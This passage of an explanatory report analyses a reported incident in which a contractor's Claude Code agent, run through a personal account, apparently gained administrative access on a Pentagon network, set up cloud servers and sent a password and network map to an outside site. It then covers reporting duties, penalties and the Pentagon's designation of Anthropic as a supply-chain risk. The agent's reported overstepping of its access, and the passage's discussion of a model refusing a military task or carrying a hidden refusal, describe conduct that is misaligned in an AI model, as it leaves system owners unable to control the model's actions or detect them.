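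WIRED's wording also goes further than the proposal. The FAR governs contracts, so it would not set reporting duties for the department's own employees. The proposal also covers only a "CUI incident", which means unauthorized disclosure of CUI, improper changes to it, its destruction, or unauthorized access to the system that holds it. Careless handling, such as a missing label, would not count unless it led to one of those results. Law firms disagree about whether the definition includes suspected incidents. Wiley and Mayer Brown report that the council dropped them, while Greenberg Traurig's *RFO Rulemaking Gives Contractors a Second Opportunity to Comment* (2026) describes a duty to report both suspected and confirmed incidents.

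### What the defense clause requires

The duty to report within 72 hours comes from a clause in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's additions to the FAR. The clause's current text, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), dates from May 2024. Contracting officers must include it in all Pentagon solicitations except those solely for off-the-shelf commercial products, according to Miles & Stockbridge's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’* (2026). Accenture's contract therefore very probably contained the clause if a defense agency awarded it, but may not have if a civilian agency did.

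The Pentagon changed related policies in 2026 but did not change the duty to report under clause 7012. In February it moved the policy accompanying the clause to another part of the DFARS. On 13 July it suspended the next phase of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its scheme for checking contractors' security, but the memo announcing this confirmed that the clause was still in effect. A later Department of War (2026) memo on contract terms also requires compliance with the clause's baseline security standard.

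Clause 7012 defines a "cyber incident" as actions taken through computer networks that result in a compromise, or in an actual or "potentially adverse effect" on a system or the information in it. A "compromise" can be a disclosure of information to unauthorized persons, or a violation of a system's security policy in which an unauthorized disclosure, change, loss or destruction, intentional or not, "may have occurred".

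These definitions are broad enough to cover an incident with no hacker and no proof that anything leaked. If the agent sent a password and a network map to an outside website, that was a cyber incident. Even without the transfer, running non-public code through a personal AI account would probably qualify, because it broke the rules and may have disclosed the code to people with no right to see it. The duty applies however minor the incident, so Accenture could not excuse a late report on the grounds that its staff thought the matter minor.

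A contractor that discovers an incident within the clause's scope must do the following:

- Review its systems for evidence of compromise, identifying the affected computers, servers, data and user accounts. The review extends to other systems on its network that the incident may have exposed.
- Report to the Defense Department through DIBNet, its web portal for defense companies, within 72 hours of discovery. Filing requires a department-approved digital certificate.
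- Send any malicious software that it isolates to the department's Cyber Crime Center, and not to the contracting officer.
- Preserve images (exact copies) of all known affected systems, along with relevant records of network traffic, for at least 90 days after filing the report.
- On request, give the department access to further information or equipment for forensic analysis, and supply what it has preserved if the department decides to assess the damage.

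The 90-day period for preserving evidence starts when the contractor files its report, so the clause never allows a contractor that doesn't file to delete the evidence.

### Whether the clause covers a Pentagon system

The reporting duty arises when an incident affects a "covered contractor information system" or the protected information inside it. The clause defines this as an unclassified system that is "owned, or operated by or for, a contractor" and handles covered defense information, which is roughly the Pentagon's CUI. (The duty also covers incidents that affect a contractor's ability to provide support that its contract designates as critical to military operations, such as airlift. Nothing in WIRED's account suggests a contract of that kind.)

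On the narrow reading, the clause does not cover this case. The Pentagon owned the system and ran NIPRNet, and the worker was a user with a login. The sensitive information at risk was in the government's system. In the Pentagon's instructions to its contracting officers, *204.7302 Policy* (2026), the duty to provide adequate security is also tied to covered contractor systems.

That reading is wrong if Accenture operated the system, because the definition covers systems that a contractor operates as well as those it owns. The clause has separate security requirements for covered contractor systems that form part of an IT service "operated on behalf of the Government." A system can therefore serve the Pentagon, and look like a Pentagon system to its users, but still count as a contractor's system under the clause. The agent reportedly gained administrative access and set up cloud servers,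 which suggests that the worker helped to run at least part of the environment. But agencies also give outside developers powerful accounts on systems they run themselves. The contract, which is not public, would show who was responsible for operating the system.

The reporting duty could also apply because of the worker's computer, where Claude Code normally runs and keeps its transcripts. If Accenture owned the computer and it held non-public project code, it could be a covered contractor system. An incident that exposed the code on it would then be reportable regardless of who ran the Pentagon system. A government-issued laptop would not normally meet the definition. A laptop the worker owned is harder to classify, since one could argue the worker was operating it for Accenture.

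Treating Anthropic's servers as Accenture's system is harder to justify, because nobody has reported that Accenture chose the service or knew about it at the start.

If Accenture supplied the environment to the Pentagon as a cloud service, a companion clause, 252.239-7010, may matter more. *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information, Cyber Incident Reporting, and Cloud Computing*, a January 2026 Federal Register notice, includes incidents within cloud services among the incidents contractors must report. It also refers to incidents "on unclassified networks or information systems" without specifying whose. That wording seems to support a broad duty, but it comes from a summary of paperwork and cannot widen the clause.

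The proposed FAR rule might not resolve the question either. Its definition of a CUI incident refers to the system that holds the information, regardless of who owns that system. However, the January 2025 version left incidents at federally controlled facilities to each agency's guidance, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Proposes New FAR CUI Rule* (2025). The June version would still have agencies record on a standard form whether CUI will be at a federal or non-federal facility. A leak from a Pentagon system might therefore still fall under the Pentagon's own procedures after the rule becomes final.

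### Duties that come with access to a government system

Even on the narrow reading, Accenture would still have had to report the incident. Clause 7012 expressly preserves any other reporting duties that apply to a contractor's unclassified systems, and people who log in to government systems have duties of their own.

The 2014 text of DoDI 8500.01, the department's general cybersecurity instruction, required users to report security events immediately to the system's security officer, and to report any suspected compromise of their passwords or other login credentials. Both requirements would apply to the worker's reported conduct from the moment the worker realized where the password had gone. The report would go to an official responsible for the system and need not go through DIBNet.

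Under section 2002.16 of the government-wide CUI regulation, agencies' agreements with outside organizations that receive CUI should require them to report any failure to follow the handling rules. This duty is broader than the one in the defense clause because it covers failures that do not cause a disclosure, but the section sets no 72-hour limit. Accenture's contract may also have included the system's own incident procedures.

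These duties make it likely that somebody on Accenture's side had to notify the government quickly. Matt Triner is therefore probably right that a company would have to report such an incident, whichever rule he had in mind. It is less certain that the strict 72-hour deadline applied.

The government may also have known already. If the department's own monitoring found the agent, officials could have started their response without hearing from Accenture. Clause 7012 has no exception for incidents the government discovers first, so any duty under it would remain, but a missing report would then have done less practical damage.

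### When the 72 hours start

The clause does not define "discovery" or specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. That matters a great deal when an agent runs for two months. This example uses invented dates and assumes that clause 7012 applied.

| Who learns what | When | Deadline if this is "discovery" |
|---|---|---|
| The worker connects the agent through a personal account | Monday 1 June, 9 a.m. | Thursday 4 June, 9 a.m. |
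| The worker notices that the agent sent a password to a website | Thursday 11 June, 9 a.m. | Sunday 14 June, 9 a.m. |
| A supervisor learns of the personal account but not of the transfer | Monday 6 July, 9 a.m. | Thursday 9 July, 9 a.m. |
| Accenture's security team finds the transfer in its logs | Friday 31 July, 4 p.m. | Monday 3 August, 4 p.m. |

The first date is hard to defend. If the worker's own act of connecting the agent counted as the company's discovery, Accenture would have been late before anyone else there could have known. The second date is more plausible. American courts often treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the employer, with an exception for employees who act against the employer's interests. That exception may cover a worker who hides a mistake, but it may not cover one who simply thinks the agent is a faster way to do the job.

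By 6 July the company has a much weaker excuse for not reporting. The supervisor doesn't know about the password, but does know that someone ran non-public code through an unauthorized service. Since a compromise includes a policy violation in which a disclosure "may have occurred," this is probably enough to require a report. A supervisor who treated the matter as a breach of office rules and told the worker to stop could have started the 72-hour period without realizing it.

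The latest start date Accenture could reasonably argue for is the date of its security team's finding. The 72 hours run from the discovery of the incident and include the weekend. The contractor must review the evidence, but the deadline doesn't wait for a full investigation. The FAR Council's reasoning for its own rule supports this reading. If the 72 hours give a contractor time to decide whether an event qualifies, they must already be running while it decides. If Pentagon officials had found the agent first, the 72 hours would have started no later than when they told Accenture.

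Starting late also means losing evidence. Claude Code deletes local transcripts after 30 days by default, so the record of the 11 June session would disappear around 11 July. If the supervisor had raised the alarm on 6 July, the company could have saved the record. By the time the security team found the transfer, the company would have had to reconstruct the session from other logs.

A report on the fourth day would have been late under any of these starting points. But WIRED's sources said that Accenture did not *initially* report, and if they meant only the first day or two, the company could still have met the deadline.

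### Whether contractors lose work by reporting

Triner attributes companies' silence to commercial pressure. In 凤凰网's account of the interview, he says they face demand for fast, cheap work and risk losing the contract if they admit to an incident. Nobody has shown that this reasoning influenced Accenture.

Under the Pentagon's long-standing procurement policy, a contracting officer may not treat a reported incident, by itself, as evidence that the contractor failed to provide adequate security. The officer must consult the department's cybersecurity staff before judging whether the contractor complied with the clause. The policy moved within the DFARS in February 2026, and Miles & Stockbridge found only minor changes to its content.

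Clause 7012 also requires the government to guard against unauthorized release of information that identifies the contractor or reveals its trade secrets, so a company can report an incident without expecting the department to publish its name.

But these protections leave most of the commercial risk in place, including the risk of losing future contracts. Under the policy, an official may not condemn a contractor merely for filing a report, but may still consider what the report reveals. In this case it would reveal a personal AI account on a restricted system, which is much more damaging evidence than the incident alone. The government may also pass contractors' information to law enforcement and counterintelligence investigators, and may use the report for any lawful government purpose, within the limits of other laws and policies.

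The clause's protections apply to companies but not to their workers. A worker is the person most likely to know about an incident first, and might lose a job and access to government systems by speaking up. Triner's argument may be stronger for individuals than for the contractors he was discussing.

Contractors use the system. The Pentagon's January notice estimates 1,971 respondents and 16,223 responses a year, but these figures cover paperwork under a group of related rules, so they don't show how many incidents companies report or hide. The FBI removed an Accenture contractor in October, but this is poor evidence that disclosure itself brings punishment, because the bureau blamed the missed security patch.

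The FAR Council's proposal drops earlier language on contractors' financial liability for CUI incidents, which should make contractors less afraid to report them. According to Greenberg Traurig, it also drops provisions on protecting contractors' information. That change would discourage reporting. Mayer Brown notes that incidents and compliance failures could still lead to termination or exclusion from new contracts. A company that conceals an incident also faces legal risks if it is found out.

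### Accenture's claim of full compliance

Accenture claims that it met all its obligations. Whether that is true of its reporting obligations depends on what happened and who ran the system.

| Reading | The claim is true if | The claim is false if |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happened that met the definition of an incident | No other rule required a report | Another rule did, for example on mishandled CUI, and Accenture ignored it |
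| The Pentagon ran the system, and the incident affected no Accenture system | Accenture and its staff met the reporting terms of the contract and of network access | Those terms required a report and nobody made it in time |
| Accenture ran all or part of the system | It reported within 72 hours of discovery | It reported later or not at all |
| The incident exposed covered information on an Accenture computer | It reported within 72 hours of discovery | It reported later or not at all |
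| Accenture supplied the system as a cloud service | It made the report that the cloud clause required | It did not |

The proposed FAR rule has no place in the table because it was not in force, and Accenture could not have broken it.

If WIRED's account is accurate, the first reading is very hard to defend because the definition of a cyber incident is so broad. Accenture's best legal argument would be the second reading, that an incident occurred on the government's system and clause 7012 therefore did not apply. That would fit the company's refusal to dispute that some kind of incident had occurred. People with government logins would still have duties, however, and Accenture could claim full compliance only if its staff had met them or if the contract did not make the company responsible for them.

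The statement also covers cloud services. Where clause 7012 applies to a contractor's own systems, any outside cloud service the contractor intends to use for covered information must meet security standards equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate, a federal baseline for cloud services. A personal AI subscription is unlikely to qualify. Accenture could reply that it never intended to use one and that the worker acted alone.

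Accenture has not said publicly whether it filed a report. Under the clause, a cyber incident report counts as information created by or for the Defense Department, so even a contractor that had filed on time might hesitate to tell a reporter about it, especially when the department refuses to discuss its networks.

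## Penalties for contractors that fail on security

Even if Accenture missed no reporting deadline, the government can respond to a security failure in other ways, from cancelling one person's login to barring a company from new federal contracts. The harsher measures generally require more proof.

| Measure | Who decides | What the decision-maker must find |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from the project | The agency or the employer | Usually only that it no longer wants the person on the work, subject to the contract |
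| Loss of system access | The officials responsible for the system | A breach of the access rules or a risk to the system |
| Loss of security clearance | The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, with a right to a hearing | Doubt about the person's reliability, which counts against the person |
| Termination for convenience | The contracting officer | That ending the contract serves the government's interest |
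| Termination for default | The contracting officer | A failure to perform the contract |
| Suspension from new contracts | The agency's suspending official | Adequate evidence of misconduct and an immediate need to protect the government |
| Debarment | The agency's debarring official | That serious misconduct more likely than not took place |
| False Claims Act liability | A court, unless the parties settle | A knowingly false claim or statement that mattered to payment |
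| Criminal conviction | A court | Guilt beyond a reasonable doubt |

### The FBI's removal of one person

The nearest precedent came on 5 October 2026, when the FBI removed an Accenture contractor after the breach of its employees' data. Accounts of the case are easy to misread because "contractor" can mean a company or a person who works for one.

The FBI removed an individual contractor after a data breach. Its cyber chief, Brett Leatherman, distinguished the contractor who missed the patch from the "third-party organization" that managed the platform. *Exclusive-Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say* (Winter and Satter, 2026), a Reuters report, cited two sources who identified the organization as Accenture. Reuters could not identify the contractor or establish whether they still had a job. Accenture told Reuters that it would continue to support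 the bureau. No later step against the company has come to light.

The same sources said the platform was PeopleSoft, Oracle's human resources software. In June, Google had warned of a campaign linked to ShinyHunters against PeopleSoft users, and Oracle issued an alert and fixes the same day. ShinyHunters said it used PeopleSoft to break into the FBI's job site in September. The exposed data included descriptions of named employees' counterintelligence work, street addresses of human intelligence operatives, and medical and psychiatric records.

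That is far more harm than anyone has reported from the NIPRNet episode, yet the only known penalty was against one person. Removing a person is quick, needs little proof and lets an agency keep a company it depends on. The Pentagon has the same reasons to prefer this penalty.

A worker with a security clearance could also lose it, which would rule out most intelligence work, not just one project. Nobody has reported whether this worker had a clearance. The 2017 national guidelines for clearance decisions list sending protected information to an unauthorized computer system as a security concern. Mitigating factors include minor misuse meant purely to make work more efficient, and accidents that the person promptly reported and tried to correct. The worker reportedly wanted only to write and deploy code, which would help, but two months of administrative access for an outside agent would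 be hard to describe as minor.

### Ending the contract or barring the company

A contracting officer can end a federal contract for the government's convenience without alleging fault, though the government then normally pays for work already done and some of the cost of stopping. Termination for default is harsher because the contractor may have to cover the extra cost of a replacement. For many kinds of breach, the officer must first give the contractor time, usually ten days, to fix the problem. If someone had already removed the agent and patched the vulnerability, Accenture could argue there was nothing left to fix.

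Suspension and debarment have wider effects, because a company barred by one agency normally cannot win new contracts from any other. A suspension usually lasts no more than a year unless legal proceedings begin, and a debarment generally lasts no more than three years. Existing contracts can continue. Both measures are meant to protect the government from companies it cannot trust now, so a company can often avoid debarment by showing that it has dealt with the problem. Suspensions of large companies can be short. In 2008 the Environmental Protection Agency suspended IBM over its conduct while bidding for a contract and lifted the suspension about a week later.

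The debarring official may hold a company responsible for what an employee did as part of the job, even if no manager approved it. The official should consider whether the company disclosed the problem promptly, investigated it fully, shared the findings and disciplined the people responsible. If officials opened a debarment case against Accenture, it would count in the company's favor if it gave them the full findings of the investigation it cites in its denial. The delay in reporting that WIRED's sources described would count against the company.

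### Suing over false statements about security

The largest financial risk usually comes from the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. A contractor is liable if it knowingly makes a false claim for payment, and "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. The falsehood must also be material, meaning it could influence the decision to pay. The government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim, and it doesn't have to show that anyone stole data.

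The Justice Department began using the law against contractors' cybersecurity failings in 2022, according to *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over allegedly failing to meet* (Starks, 2026). In one of the bigger settlements since then, the aerospace companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed on 3 November 2026 to pay $13 million. The settlement came five days after WIRED's article but concerned conduct between 2018 and 2024. The government alleged that ILC billed the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA while knowing that it had not met its contracts' security requirements. Among other things, ILC allegedly stored sensitive data with an outside cloud company without proper safeguards. Its parent company, Ingersoll Rand, said it had inherited the problem when it bought ILC Dover and that it settled without admitting liability.

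Other recent settlements are smaller. Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 over security requirements in a Pentagon contract, the Justice Department announced on 1 September in *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M to Settle False Claims* (2026). In June, LOGZONE, an Alabama logistics company, agreed to pay $507,144 over its Navy contracts, according to the department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*.

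Such sums are tiny for a company of Accenture's size. Accenture (2026) reported $18.7 billion in revenue for the three months to 31 May, so $13 million is about an hour and a half of sales. But damages depend partly on what the government paid under the contract, so a case over one of Accenture's large awards could cost much more.

The law also rewards insiders who sue. Philip Root, ILC's former director of cybersecurity, brought the allegations and will receive $2.35 million, about 18 percent of the settlement. An Accenture employee who knew of false statements could bring a similar suit. Courts normally dismiss suits that repeat allegations already in the news unless the person suing is an original source of the information, so having read WIRED's article would generally not be enough.

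### The indictment of a former Accenture manager

People who mislead the government about security can also face prison. On 9 December 2025 a federal grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former senior manager at a government contractor, for allegedly deceiving auditors and the Army about a cloud platform. The Justice Department's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025) does not name her employer. Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025) identifies it as Accenture Federal Services, partly from what appeared to be her LinkedIn profile. An Accenture spokesperson effectively confirmed this by saying the company itself had brought the matter to the government's attention.

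According to the indictment, an outside firm warned in June 2020 that the platform lacked more than 100 security controls, and Hillmer approved a submission to government auditors a month later. Prosecutors say security plans submitted afterwards falsely described multi-factor authentication, continuous monitoring and other controls as "fully implemented". She faces two counts of wire fraud, one of major government fraud and two of obstructing a federal audit. Each wire fraud count has a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison.

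The charges remain allegations. After a hearing on 29 April 2026 in *United States of America v. Danielle Hillmer*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused Hillmer's request for a more detailed list of the alleged false statements. No verdict or plea has come to light.

The Justice Department opened a civil and criminal inquiry into Accenture Federal Services after the company made a voluntary disclosure. Accenture still listed the inquiry as unresolved in its report for the quarter that ended on 31 May 2026, and warned investors that it could lead to False Claims Act penalties, terminated contracts, suspended payments and debarment. Accenture had disclosed the inquiry by 2023 and has won large defense contracts since, so the open investigation has not amounted to an informal ban.

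The controls at issue included privilege management, central log collection and real-time alerts. Controls like these might also expose an agent working under someone else's login. But that platform was a different system, and the events took place about five years earlier. Prosecutors charged Hillmer with falsely telling assessors and customers that the controls were in place, not simply with lacking them.

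### Whether CMMC would catch a personal AI account

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) because contractors' statements about their own security were often unreliable. A company that handles controlled unclassified information (CUI) normally needs Level 2, the second of three levels, which checks compliance with 110 requirements from the NIST standard SP 800-171 on matters such as access, logging, software installation and network monitoring. A senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies, and a knowingly false affirmation could support a False Claims Act case.

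The scheme began to enter contracts on 10 November 2025, mostly through self-assessment. Its second phase, due a year later, would have made outside assessments much more common for Level 2. Its suspension in July 2026 left companies largely assessing themselves.

LOGZONE gave itself a perfect score of 110, but a Pentagon audit in 2024 produced a negative score, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Under the Pentagon's scoring method, a company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each unmet requirement, so a negative score means that at least 23 requirements were unmet. DefenseScoop (2026) noted that the case was not an explicit violation of CMMC, but it involved the same NIST requirements.

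Like the reporting clause, CMMC covers contractors' systems, so it might reach the worker's computer but not a coding environment that the government ran. Where the scheme applies, several Level 2 requirements bear on a personal AI account:

- The company must control connections to outside systems and limit how its staff use them.
- It must control which programs can run, and monitor software that users install.
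- Its network must block traffic by default and allow only approved exceptions.
- It must watch incoming and outgoing traffic for signs of attack, and identify unauthorized use of its systems.

A company that strictly enforced all of these requirements would have a fair chance of blocking Claude Code or noticing its traffic. An assessment would be much less likely to find a worker's account. Level 2 assessments take place every three years, and assessors check that the controls work by examining documents, interviewing staff and testing a sample of systems. A worker could subscribe the week after the assessors left. The requirements also don't mention AI agents, so a company could pass without having considered how an agent might use an employee's login.

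### Which penalties the reported facts could support

If WIRED's report is accurate, the worker's use of a personal account would alone justify removing them, withdrawing their access and reviewing any clearance. Even these steps would require some evidence that is not public, because the system reportedly recorded the agent's actions as the worker's own. To show that an agent was involved, investigators would need the worker's admission, records from the computer or Anthropic's account data.

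Judging whether termination for default is justified would require checking the contract to see if the company had promised to keep unauthorized tools off the system. The case for termination would be stronger if managers knew about the agent or if the company failed to act once it found out.

Debarment looks unlikely on what is known. WIRED described one worker's conduct and a slow response, and a debarring official would want to know how far up the company people knew about it. The official could also ask whether the FBI breach, the Hillmer case and this episode form a pattern. They have little in common beyond the company. The first involved a missed patch, the second alleged lies to auditors, and the third an unapproved AI tool. An official might still see weak supervision behind all three, but would need evidence of how Accenture managed the people involved.

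A False Claims Act case requires a false statement or claim, and so far nobody has reported that Accenture lied about its security to get paid. The useful evidence would be its self-assessment scores, annual affirmations, invoices, and whatever it told the Pentagon after the discovery. If officials learned of the agent and continued to pay in full, Accenture could argue that the breach was not material, and the Supreme Court has treated such payments as strong evidence for that argument.

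The worker would be difficult to prosecute. The main federal computer-crime law punishes people who enter a computer, or parts of it, without permission. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, using a valid login for a forbidden purpose has generally not violated that law. Prosecutors might argue that the worker had no authority to give an outside agent access. They would have a simpler case if the worker had lied to investigators afterwards, but nobody has alleged that.

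## The Pentagon's bar on Claude

When WIRED published its article on 29 October 2026, Defense Department staff could not use Claude, even through an official account. The bar arose from a contract dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, not from leaked passwords. The dispute led Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. This designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it restricts use of the supplier's products.

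The bar may not have applied to the worker, because the worker was employed by Accenture rather than the department and the incident happened some time before the article.

### The dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In June 2025 the government authorized Claude for cloud systems that handle CUI, and in July the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. So for a while, a defense team could properly have used Claude on the kind of information WIRED described, provided it used a government service.

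The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides were negotiating over adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's portal of approved AI tools. The department wanted the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably.

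In January, after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked the data company Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, took it as a warning that the software might refuse to work in the next raid. Until recently Claude had been the only AI model authorized for classified settings, so the military had no substitute ready.

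On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation on X. Hegseth also barred any company that does business with the military from doing business with Anthropic.

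### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, under two statutes. Each statute has its own process for judicial review, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts (Mayer Brown, 2026), and it won in one and lost in the other.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A law of about 2010 on threats to sensitive military IT | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
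| Court | Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin | D.C. Circuit, by two votes to one |
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Holding | Anthropic did not meet the definition of a risk, and the government retaliated against it for protected speech | The department had ample support for finding a risk, and the Constitution did not forbid the exclusion |
| Present effect | The designation is void | The designation is in force |

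The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as a law against covert acts, so it did not fit a company that openly insisted on contract terms. Section 4713 covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that this requires no bad motive, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

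The two rulings are compatible on the definitions, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They are much harder to reconcile on the government's motive. Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing them. The D.C. Circuit found that the department excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

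The judges also disagreed about whether Anthropic deserved a hearing before the Pentagon acted. Lin saw no emergency that justified acting without one. The D.C. Circuit thought the need for speed was sufficient justification. It also thought any failure to give notice under the statute was harmless, since Anthropic had been able to respond later and Hegseth had rejected its arguments on 3 June.

The Pentagon needs only one valid designation to keep Claude out. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that even Lin's order leaves the department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the department continue removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work, according to the Associated Press report *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

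### The case for the designation and the case against it

The Pentagon's case rests on its dependence on Anthropic. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot reach a model once the department has deployed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic, which trains each new version, could build in a refusal that the department would not discover until it needed the tool. The D.C. Circuit accepted this argument, reasoning that the department cannot keep using an old version forever. It also accepted a complete exclusion, because checking every use of Claude by every major contractor would be slow and expensive.

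Anthropic says its two restrictions were contract terms, with no technical mechanism to enforce them. It cannot see the department's prompts, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that the Pentagon could have bought a different model if it disliked the terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

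Anthropic can also point to officials' conduct. Hegseth had threatened to force the company to supply the same product he then called a danger. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Agencies later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model for cybersecurity.

The worry about updates is reasonable because testing could miss a hidden change, but it applies to every AI supplier. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed from its competitors mainly in being willing to refuse. That is a good reason for a military customer to buy elsewhere, but a weaker one for declaring the company a security threat. The Pentagon's best reply is that ordinary purchasing decisions may not keep Claude out of other contractors' products. Lin was unconvinced,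 partly because Michael's memo had not given this reason and partly because procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors.

Both courts considered the department's fear that Anthropic would make Claude refuse a military task. The reported incident on NIPRNet involved a different risk. In WIRED's account, a user gave the agent too much access, and nobody has suggested that Anthropic tampered with the model.

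### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with precedents and with Lin's ruling.

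The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had raised a similar concern about power over contractors. She thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive and deceptive acts. Otherwise, she warned, any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation.

Seventeen former national security officials filed a supporting brief on 20 October. They include Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and the former national security advisors Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* that they call the security rationale a pretext, since officials announced the penalty on social media before preparing any formal justification. They also argue that the ruling will govern how the Pentagon treats every defense contractor, because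 Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over these cases and "no other court can revisit it." The quoted claim is slightly overstated, because Anthropic could still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

The petition was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. The court appears not to have ruled on the petition by 6 December. A rehearing alone would not lift the bar, which lasts until a court suspends or overturns the designation, or the department withdraws it.

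Both rulings, the petition and the officials' brief came before WIRED's article, so none of them could have cited the Accenture report. No later filing is known to cite it, and neither side appears to have publicly connected it to the lawsuits. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary updated on 16 November, doesn't mention it, though a short summary could easily omit a passing reference. WIRED itself made the connection by noting that the department bars its staff from using Claude.

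The report would probably do little to help the Pentagon in court. Judges normally assess an agency's decision on the information the agency had at the time, and Hegseth last reviewed the designation in June. To use the report, the department would also have to confirm an incident it refuses to discuss.

### Whom the bar binds

The position of the department's own staff is clearest. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems and networks within 180 days, a period that ended at the start of September. (Lin's order dates the memo 5 March, while the D.C. Circuit gives 6 March for the instruction.)

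The memo also covered defense contractors and required components to write the restriction into all current and future contracts. It is less clear how much of a contractor's work this affects. During the California case, Justice Department lawyers said the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a Pentagon national security system. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the department could still forbid this, but not under that designation.

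The concession would probably not be much of a defense, though it sounds very close to what the worker was reportedly doing. It concerned only the designation that Lin later set aside. It also dealt with Claude as a tool for writing software, whereas WIRED's sources described an agent with administrative access working inside a government system. The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation because of the risk of integrating Claude into the department's information systems, whether by the department or a contractor.

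The bar does not apply to contractors' business unrelated to the Pentagon. Hegseth's February post had extended it to that business, but the government later conceded that no statute allowed him to do so, and Lin blocked the order. Accenture may therefore use Claude for a commercial client. The Justice Department also said that the section 3252 designation did not prevent defense contractors from using Claude in work for other federal agencies.

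Many companies have been more cautious than the law requires. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company that permits Claude for some clients but forbids it for Pentagon work has to rely on its employees to keep the work separate. A complete ban is simpler, but it does not stop employees from buying private subscriptions.

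### Whether the bar applied during the incident

WIRED's remark that Claude was off limits described the position in late October. The months of the incident itself are not public.

The agent reportedly ran for two months in 2026. If the run began on 1 January, it would have ended around 1 March, just before the formal designation. If it began more than a few days into January, it overlapped with the designation. Claude was therefore probably under a designation for at least part of the run, though the worker could have connected the agent before there was any bar.

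The rules then changed several times:

- From early March the department was phasing Claude out, and the military was still using it in the war with Iran. The phase-out gave offices time to replace tools they already had. It did not authorize anyone to start using a private account.
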